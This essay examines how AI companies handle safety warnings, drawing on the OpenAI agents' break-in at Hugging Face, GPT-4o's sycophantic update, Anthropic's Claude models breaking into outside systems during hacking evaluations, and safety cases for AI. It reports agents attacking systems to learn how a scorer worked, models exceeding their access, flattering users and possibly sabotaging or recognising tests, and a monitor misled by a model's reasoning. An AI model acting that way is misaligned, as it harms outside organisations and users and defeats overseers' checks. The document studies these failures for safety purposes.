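METR published its report on the agents on the same day as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's post describes it as an independent investigation. METR examined the agents' behaviour independently, but it did not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the evaluation itself had contributed. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned remedies.

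The agreed period was also narrow. It began on 26 June, which excluded the observation in May, and virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The two reports therefore support each other on much of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An outside investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has some of the same difficulty as Boeing's authorized representatives, in a milder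 form.

A second account was useful for understanding the agents' motives. OpenAI's post describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, because many of them already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's post also mentions the agents' interest in the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. But a company that read only about the search for solutions might put its effort into hiding the answers, which would do little to stop agents that could already produce them. Nobody outside OpenAI has similarly checked its account of 27 June.

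### Unease against good metrics

A warning did reach decision-makers before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later and published an explanation in early May.

Before a launch, OpenAI's staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. According to FXStreet (2025), OpenAI said it had launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was "the wrong call".

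None of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Part of the problem was therefore that nobody had produced a finding. The testers had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers, as Roger Boisjoly did on the evening before Challenger's launch.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because such a test measures whether people like a model, and people may like a model because it flatters them. Suppose the testers' unease justified a 30% chance that the update was too sycophantic, and that users would prefer a sycophantic version 80% of the time and an ordinary good update 60% of the time. After a favourable test, the chance of excessive sycophancy would be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%. On these invented figures, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried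 about sycophancy.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. OpenAI describes these checks as a human sanity check for problems that the automated evaluations might miss, and they can rarely serve that purpose if good scores are enough to override the testers. But testers presumably often feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. OpenAI has not published how often that happens, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

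It is also unclear how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries), is more detailed. In the Khaleej Times reprint, four employees describe a version called HH, which users preferred and came back to more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. The Decoder, a technology site, summarised the same events and reported that the team had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that management went ahead to prioritise engagement.

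If managers received that specific warning, they disregarded it. If they heard only that the model felt slightly off, someone may have softened the warning before it reached them, or the testers may never have stated it clearly. OpenAI's explanation and the employees' accounts could also describe different groups of testers. The testers' original messages to management would probably show which happened, but OpenAI's explanation does not quote them.

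Some evidence of a problem had reached the company's leaders without passing through the reporting chain. In March, before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Such emails can be hard to interpret. These described a product that people loved, and an executive would have needed some idea of how excessive flattery affects vulnerable users to read them as a warning.

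### Transcripts that nobody had read

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began looking for similar break-ins and found three within a day. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had given them access.

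The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not detected the activity either. In OpenAI's case, staff noticed part of the problem but the information was not passed on. At Anthropic, there was apparently no finding to pass on, although the evidence was in the transcripts. In one of them, the model wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" if the internet it could see was real.

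Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had noticed the three incidents. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it can easily miss a rare and serious one. The July search covered 141,006 runs, six of which were part of the incidents. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Anthropic does not give the size of its samples.

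The same post describes a problem closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed these flags as false positives, which kept the faulty environments in use longer. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents. By the spring, the company was also creating environments faster than it could vet them. A reviewer with a long queue has a reason to accept that a flag is a false positive, and dismissing it leaves managers with no sign of a problem. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal. A second reviewer could also check a random sample of dismissed flags, as Tullock suggested for subordinates' work in general.

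In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the first report. The July search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, whose outside review had not yet properly begun. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

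Anthropic had relied on AI agents to review the transcripts in the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its first report gave the exact number of runs reviewed, which makes a search sound complete. Readers could not tell that the number left out other runs with internet access.

Anthropic also corrected its account of the cause. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

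The July wording is an example of uncertainty absorption. In the transcripts, Claude wrote that it was in a simulation, and the report turned this into a statement about its beliefs. "Claude wrote that this was a simulation, and we have not tested whether it believed so" would have been only slightly longer. The difference could affect a decision, because an executive who thinks the problem is operational may pay for better sandboxes and leave the model's training alone. Anthropic said in July that the post reflected its current understanding, but readers cannot tell from such a general caveat which claim is most likely to change.

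The September assessment also reports weaknesses in Anthropic's ability to detect such behaviour. The company's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When it tested new monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Unlike OpenAI's claim about earlier paging, this result identifies a specific weakness that might also affect detection of the next incident.

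Anthropic's agreement with METR allows for a wider investigation than the one at OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could ask employees what they had noticed and whom they told, but Anthropic does not say in its description of the agreement that METR will do so.

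### What companies choose to publish

The companies that published these accounts all have customers, competitors and possible legal claims to consider. OpenAI lists outside lawyers among its key partners in the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Its report names no staff and identifies few by role, whereas the Rogers Commission's report lets readers follow a warning from Boisjoly to Lund, Mulloy and Reinartz and see where it stopped. Anthropic wrote that its approach was consistent with a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for faults in the system without blaming individuals. Such a review can encourage employees to be candid with investigators. But when a company publishes only the blameless review, outsiders can't tell whether a warning stopped with a junior engineer or a vice president.

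OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons. When OpenAI published it on 26 August, the company was still reviewing how staff had detected and responded to the early signals. The report does not cover other ways staff may have raised concerns, such as emailing executives.

Outside pressure affects what becomes public. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In the days after OpenAI's first statement, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Anthropic deserves more credit for its disclosure, because the affected organisations it had reached did not know about the intrusions until it told them. But it searched for the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement. An intrusion by an agent would go unreported if neither the system's owner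 nor the developer looked for it.

An outside assessor doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about a different subject, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers see those conclusions without most of that evidence, much like an executive who gets a one-line safety rating.

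Companies also tend to write incident reports only about failures. No AI company has published a record of its alerts comparable to the Rogers Commission's appendix, which also covered the flights that landed safely. If OpenAI's on-call staff closed 500 alerts that summer the way they closed the one on 27 June, and only that one preceded a break-in, their advice would look like an understandable mistake. It would look much worse if they closed only five. OpenAI could probably count these alerts from its own records.

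Anthropic plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it sets those criteria before it knows the results, and they cover false alarms, outsiders could begin to estimate how often staff dismiss a warning that later proves serious.

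## What AI company employees say about warnings to executives

In late September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had emailed executives to complain about poor monitoring of tests and were told that testing had to move fast to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in contains no such exchange because it covers what responders did, not what staff wrote to executives.

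These executives received the employees' warning directly, with no one in between to shorten it, so a better reporting template would have changed nothing. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, by contrast, approved Challenger's launch without hearing of the engineers' objections.

This appears to be a case of disregard, though only if the reader understood the warning. The answer addressed the downsides of delay but not whether the monitoring was adequate. An executive might have thought other safeguards were sufficient, or read the email as a general complaint about workload. "Monitoring is poor" leaves the reader to work out what could go wrong, whereas "If an agent gets onto the internet during this test, nobody will know for days" is much harder to dismiss for the sake of a schedule. The complaint about monitoring is credible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors were not running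 on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

### Tests that have to finish by a date

Employees had described similar pressure two years earlier. In July 2024, The Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pushed to hurry the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A company representative confirmed that the team had done the tests in one week and said this was enough time, but conceded that it was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

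A week may be enough to run a set of tests, but it is less likely to be enough to investigate a strange result. An evaluator who finds one on the sixth day has to choose between writing a vague caveat and asking for a delay. If the date is truly fixed, the request and, in a sense, the report are pointless, because no finding could change the decision.

The party is weak evidence that the date was fixed, since a company can cancel a party. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had shelved at least one launch, that of an Astra model, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Even if OpenAI will shelve a launch over a failed test, it may not do so because an employee doubts whether the test was any good.

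### When the evidence is inconclusive

The effect of a warning depends heavily on who has to prove their case. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on readiness for very advanced AI, criticised the company's published account of its approach to safety. In it, OpenAI described its cautious, staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of outdated thinking. Brundage replied on social media that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. He thought that in the document OpenAI treated concerns as alarmist and demanded "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them.

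The burden of proof can decide a launch even when the report is perfect. Suppose evaluators estimate a 10% chance that a model will cause serious harm and cannot be more precise. If the company holds a model back only when someone shows that the chance is above 50%, it launches. If it launches only when someone shows that the chance is below 1%, it waits. The two rules lead to opposite decisions on the same accurate report for any estimate between 1% and 50%, and NASA's managers switched from one kind of rule to the other in a single evening.

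Brundage was criticising a public document, so anyone can check the criticism against the text. But a passage about a model from 2019 shows at most an attitude, not how executives treated a particular warning. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This puts the burden of proof on claims of safety instead, at least for the dangers that have thresholds.

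Brundage also does not seem bitter toward OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he left in 2024 hoping to publish more freely and be more independent, and OpenAI offered to support his later work.

Jan Leike left on worse terms. He had co-led Superalignment, a team OpenAI created in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than today's. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. An article in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than Leike's complaint, because a company can take a risk seriously and still give the team working on it too few resources.

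OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, put the actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is between a twentieth and a tenth of what was promised. Allocation records could confirm or refute that figure, but no record could settle whether "backseat" is accurate.

### The author of the launch reports

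David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026.

The system cards Robinson worked on are public reports, typically several dozen pages long. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, his team at OpenAI translated internal findings, risk judgements and deployment decisions into something outsiders could follow. System cards are therefore separate from the main route by which findings reach executives, and whether a card is accurate or misleading does not show what information executives had. But QbitAI also names Robinson as the main author of the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how test results should reach OpenAI's leaders, so few people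 would have known the official route better.

Robinson mainly complains about pace. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". People who go straight from one launch report to the next may never work out what they would want to warn about, which is a different problem from fear or executives who won't listen. News coverage of the essay quotes no specific warning that an executive rejected, and Robinson describes his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices.

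He also called the industry's ways of measuring whether AI systems share human values "coarse", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The criticism is notable because his job was to explain such measures to the public. If a launch report gives a model's scores without saying how coarse the tests are, its readers will trust the scores too much. Someone could compare the 12 available system cards with the essay to see whether this doubt appears in them, and how prominently.

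Robinson thinks AI companies should copy the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Hiring such people is unlikely to be enough, since NASA and Boeing had plenty of them and warnings still got lost. But people with that experience might have recognised the pattern when agents appeared on an improvised message board for the second time.

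OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The shelved Astra launch supports his claim. That practice also roughly matches the method Robinson objected to, which looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny adds that Robinson had hired a public relations firm, which he disclosed in the essay while insisting that the decision to speak out was his alone. Hiring the firm may have affected his wording, but it has little bearing on whether his team had time to think.

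### Fear and futility

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also wrote that until the previous week, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on outside experts. If that is right, fear doesn't explain much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

The three fired employees say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The firings may affect colleagues in much the same way whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that they followed the norms of the time, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape as they worked. An employee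 who cannot tell what is allowed has reason to avoid anything that might not be, even if the company would never punish an honest warning.

A rough calculation shows how fear of being fired and doubt that a warning will work both affect whether an employee speaks up. Suppose an employee values preventing a bad launch at 100 points and losing their job at minus 500. If a warning has a 20% chance of working and a 1% chance of getting them fired, speaking up has an expected gain of 20 points and an expected loss of 5. After some colleagues lose their jobs, the employee might put the risk of being fired at 5%. The expected loss is then 25 points, and it makes more sense to keep quiet. If the risk had stayed at 1% but the employee had seen executives brush off a similar email, they might give a warning only a 4% chance of working. They would still keep quiet, because the expected gain would be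 4 points against an expected loss of 5.

When executives disregard warnings, employees may therefore stop raising them. An executive who overrules a warning for good reasons but doesn't explain them may hear fewer warnings afterwards and think the problems have gone away.

Speaking up sometimes works. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to show staff making the president change course. Employees who saw that happen would presumably put the chance of success higher than 4%.

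### How many employees share these views

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, is the broadest account of employees' doubts. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

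Neither company responded as if the concern were new, so executives have probably heard the doubts. It is too early to say they are disregarding them, because the models are still unreleased. Keeping the models for internal use would not settle the matter, as Anthropic acknowledges in its reply, and a decision to do so could attract much less outside attention than a launch.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but weak evidence of how common the view is. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, there would be 24 sources whether 1% of employees held these doubts and 30% of the doubters talked to a reporter, or 30% held them and 1% of the doubters talked. Signatures are a slightly better guide because they at least set a minimum. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about slowing automated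 AI development, but someone can support that petition and still think their own managers listen well.

A staff survey could settle some of this. Boeing's 2016 survey measured how common pressure was among its authorized representatives, which interviews could not have done. No comparable survey of AI company staff about raising concerns, with a stated sample and response rate, is well known. The response rate would matter a great deal. If 40% of staff answered and 39% of those reported pressure, the share among all staff could be anywhere from about 16% to about 76%, depending on how many of the others had also felt pressure.

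### Testimony and documents

People who resign in protest are more likely than their colleagues to think that executives ignored them, and reporters are more likely to call them. Confidentiality, on the other hand, keeps some complaints from becoming public. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out. Ordinary duties of confidentiality still apply, and they may explain why so many public complaints are about "culture". Former employees can say that a company moves too fast, but they usually can't publish the test results it didn't take the time to investigate.

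The claims therefore differ in how easily anyone could check them.

| Claim | What it rests on | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the schedule | An email exchange, as The New York Times described it | The full exchange, and any later change to the monitoring |
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week | Unnamed employees and a company representative | Dated test logs |
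| OpenAI's approach puts the burden of proof on those who worry | A public document | The document, and records of launches where the evidence was unclear |
| Superalignment got far less computing power than promised | The New Yorker's reporting, according to Tech Brew | Allocation records |
| Staff were too busy to consider big changes | Robinson's own experience | Interviews with the rest of the team |
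| Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely | More than two dozen sources, according to Mills | A survey with a known response rate |

Even the documents usually show only one side of an exchange. An executive who seems to have ignored an email may have called an engineer and got a convincing answer, or may have known about a safeguard the writer had never heard of. Investigators with access to both sides could find out what happened, but they would have to write it down for others to learn from it. Tech Brew notes that an independent investigation into the allegations behind the attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive produced no written report.

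## Safety cases as a reporting format

Executives often receive a conclusion and some of the evidence for it, but not the reasoning that connects them. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing before the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. Its nuclear, rail and defence industries use them too.

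### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim that a particular system, used in a particular way, meets a specified level of risk. The writers divide this claim into sub-claims, and divide those again until each is narrow enough for a test result or other evidence to support it directly. At each step, they give an argument that the claim is true if all its sub-claims are. They also list their assumptions, which they accept without evidence, and any defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

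Many writers draw the case as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the arguments that break claims into smaller ones, and circles for evidence. A diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the London consultancy Adelard, shows similar content with different shapes. The lines matter more than the shapes because a reader can pick any line and check whether what is below it supports what is above.

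Defeaters can apply to different parts of the tree. In the coding-model case, a log of the model planting a flaw in real software would count directly against the claim that the model is safe. Finding that the graders overlook subtle flaws would weaken the evidence. If people suspect that the model recognised the tests, "no sabotage in 200 trials" is still true, but it no longer supports a conclusion about how the model behaves at work. Philosophers call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater. A summary can easily omit it, because the statement it qualifies is true without it.

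### The 200 trials as a small case

Suppose the evaluators write a safety case for the coding model. Its top claim is that the model sabotages fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks when it works unsupervised on the company's software. The evidence for the first two sub-claims below is newly invented, and the rest comes from the original example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
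| 1. The graders would have noticed any sabotage in the trials | They found 48 of 50 flaws that staff had planted | The model may hide flaws better than staff do | Open |
| 2. The trial tasks resemble real work | A comparison with one month of real tasks | Some real tasks last for days | Open |
| 3. The model behaves the same way when it thinks it is unobserved | None | It may have recognised 30 or more trials as tests | Open; if it recognised all 200, there is no bound |
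| 4. There were enough trials to show the required rate | No sabotage in 200 trials, so a bound of 1.5% | The required rate needs about 300,000 clean trials | False |

The writers cannot honestly assert the top claim, because one sub-claim is false and another has no evidence. "No sabotage observed", the entire launch file in the original example, is now one piece of evidence for the fourth sub-claim. The suspicion about recognition has its own row, so an editor who cut it for length would be removing a visible part of the argument.

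The company's assumption that it can repair ten acts of sabotage a month belongs beside the top claim because the maximum allowed rate depends on it. If staff could repair only one a month, that maximum would be 1 in a million, and the fourth sub-claim would need ten times as many trials.

The writers could fix the case by changing the top claim. "The model sabotages fewer than 2% of tasks that it may recognise as tests" is well supported, but it doesn't help an executive decide whether to remove supervision. A claim that the model is safe when a person approves every change would be better, though it would need different evidence. Either way, the executive has to check that the top claim is about the decision they are making.

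### Five claims at 95%

A top claim can be much less certain than any of its sub-claims. Suppose the company repairs the test, runs enough trials and ends up with five sub-claims, all of which must be true for the top claim to hold. Reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Each of the five sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, even if nobody knows how they depend on one another. The chance that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the sub-claims would all fail together, which is possible here because a model that recognises tests could make several of them false at once.

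Dependence between sub-claims makes little difference to the lower end of this range, but it matters more when confidence in each sub-claim is lower. If reviewers have 80% confidence in each of five sub-claims, their confidence in the top claim should be about 33% if the sub-claims are independent, but could be as low as zero if they are not. To have 95% confidence in the top claim, reviewers would need about 99% confidence in each of the five.

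Dependence matters more when the writers offer two arguments for the same claim. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but can be as high as 10% if they share an assumption. If the model can recognise two sets of sabotage tests equally well, the second set adds little support to the first.

The 77% also depends on the five sub-claims being sufficient. If the writers forgot a sixth, no calculation on the other five will reveal it. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a case. They showed that these techniques can give implausible results, and found that proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. A formula that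 averaged confidence across 20 hazards would give a misleading 95% if the writers were certain about 19 of them and had no evidence on the last.

The simple five-claim calculation is still worth doing as a check on the word "confident". I would not print its result on the first page, where an executive might read 77% as a measured chance of safety.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

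On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

The RAF's Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, but it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry blamed the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"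 because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

That assumption affected what the writers looked for. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes them treating the case as an "archaeological" exercise, collecting old design documents that would demonstrate safety instead of looking for gaps in it. NASA, too, had come to treat a run of safe flights as evidence that known damage was acceptable. The Nimrod writers put the same kind of reassurance into a safety case, which is meant to test such claims.

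The documents did record some doubt. The Nimrod Review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one involving the hot pipe. It also found that the company had given the ministry and QinetiQ the impression at handover meetings that the work was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how much remained open. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the company's reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

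The safety case therefore recorded the doubt, as it should have, but its readers relied on what they heard at a meeting. The inquiry accused BAE Systems of concealment, so the loss of information was not purely structural. An independent adviser who had read the reports could have seen the open hazards. The inquiry's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft is less certain, because its author already knew which of the hazards had killed the crew.

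Haddon-Cave wanted to make safety cases shorter and simpler rather than abandon them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risk instead of assuming safety. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had also recommended discouraging the ubiquitous use of PowerPoint.

### Bad arguments and one-sided searches

The Nimrod case was unusually poor, but careful safety cases can contain weak reasoning too. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) surveyed safety arguments for real systems and found fallacies. Its taxonomy includes circular reasoning, unrepresentative samples and the omission of key evidence. A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion, so these findings do not mean that the systems were unsafe. But a reader who trusts a safety case because it is laid out like a proof may overlook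 flaws in its reasoning.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, makes a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A safety case may encourage this confirmation bias because its top claim gives the writers their conclusion in advance. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does.

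Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reply with a stricter kind of safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record them in the case along with the answers. They also want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the writers have considered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is close to the definition of an adequate report as one whose reader would make the same decision after seeing all the evidence.

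Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend judging evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its alternatives. In the coding-model case, a model that sabotages at the permitted rate is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass all 200 trials as one that sabotages a hundred times as often. A reader who thought the two equally likely before the trials should afterwards give the safer model a probability of only about 55%. If the safety case gave this ratio beside the result, readers would be less likely to treat 200 clean trials as strong evidence.

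Writers may still overlook the defeaters they would least like to find. A reviewer from outside the team can help, and comparing two lists of defeaters gives a rough idea of how many both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters, another independently finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so a reasonable guess is that their 10 are half of all the defeaters, which makes the total about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are still missing. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed. The estimate is probably too low here, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious defeaters and miss the same obscure ones.

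Independent challenge only partly answers Leveson's objection. A reviewer who receives a finished case starts from its top claim and the way it divides the problem, and may argue about the parts without noticing that one is missing. It would be safer to have the reviewer list ways the system could cause harm before they open the case.

### Whether readers decide better

The most useful evidence would be an experiment comparing the decisions of people who read a safety case with those of people who read an ordinary report of the same findings. No such experiment appears to be well known. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits of such cases. Such evidence can show why engineers value the format, but practitioners who have only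 used safety cases cannot say how a decision would have gone without one.

Safety records also don't show whether safety cases improve safety. After the Piper Alpha disaster, offshore operators changed their equipment and training as well as their paperwork, and they came under a new regulator, so any improvement could have several causes.

The experiment is feasible. Researchers could take a finished evaluation, plant a serious flaw such as the 30 recognised trials, and count how many readers of each format refuse the launch. If 40% of readers given an ordinary report would refuse and 60% of readers given a safety case would, the researchers would need about 97 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. They should also include sound evaluations, because a format that made readers refuse every launch would score well if all the evaluations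 were flawed. Finding nearly 200 people who make launch decisions would be hard, but safety reviewers from several industries would be a reasonable substitute.

### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases became a common proposal for advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described several arguments a developer might use, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe and that it could cause one but can be trusted not to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked on more detailed versions.

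*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The template starts from ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests and connects the results to the claim that the model lacks this ability. Each step can fail separately. For example, a model that could carry out a real attack might fail a test task because the task is harder than the attack, or because the evaluators gave it poor tools. The argument also no longer applies once a model has the ability, and OpenAI's newest models can already hack autonomously.

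*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a later sketch from the institute, does not rely on the AI being unable to cause harm. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and was trained through debates between AI systems. The case requires that the agent is good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that its honesty lasts after deployment, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The paper presents these partly as open research problems. The sketch is more useful for deciding what to study than for deciding whether to launch, as the paper acknowledges.

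### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further and published arguments about models already in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own accord. Anthropic wrote it as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. Two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, METR wrote an external one, and Anthropic released both with the report.

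The conclusion fits in one sentence, so readers can compare it with the fuller argument in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| In the full argument | In the sentence that gives the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Some risk remains | Survives, as "not fully negligible" |
| Only the model's own misaligned actions count, so human misuse is a separate matter | Survives in the words "misaligned autonomous actions" |
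| Only significant contributions to a catastrophe count | Survives as "substantially contribute", with no threshold |
| The models are Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in internal and external use | Moves to the sentence before, which refers to models deployed as of summer 2025 |
| The assessment also applies to future models within a specified scope | Vanishes |
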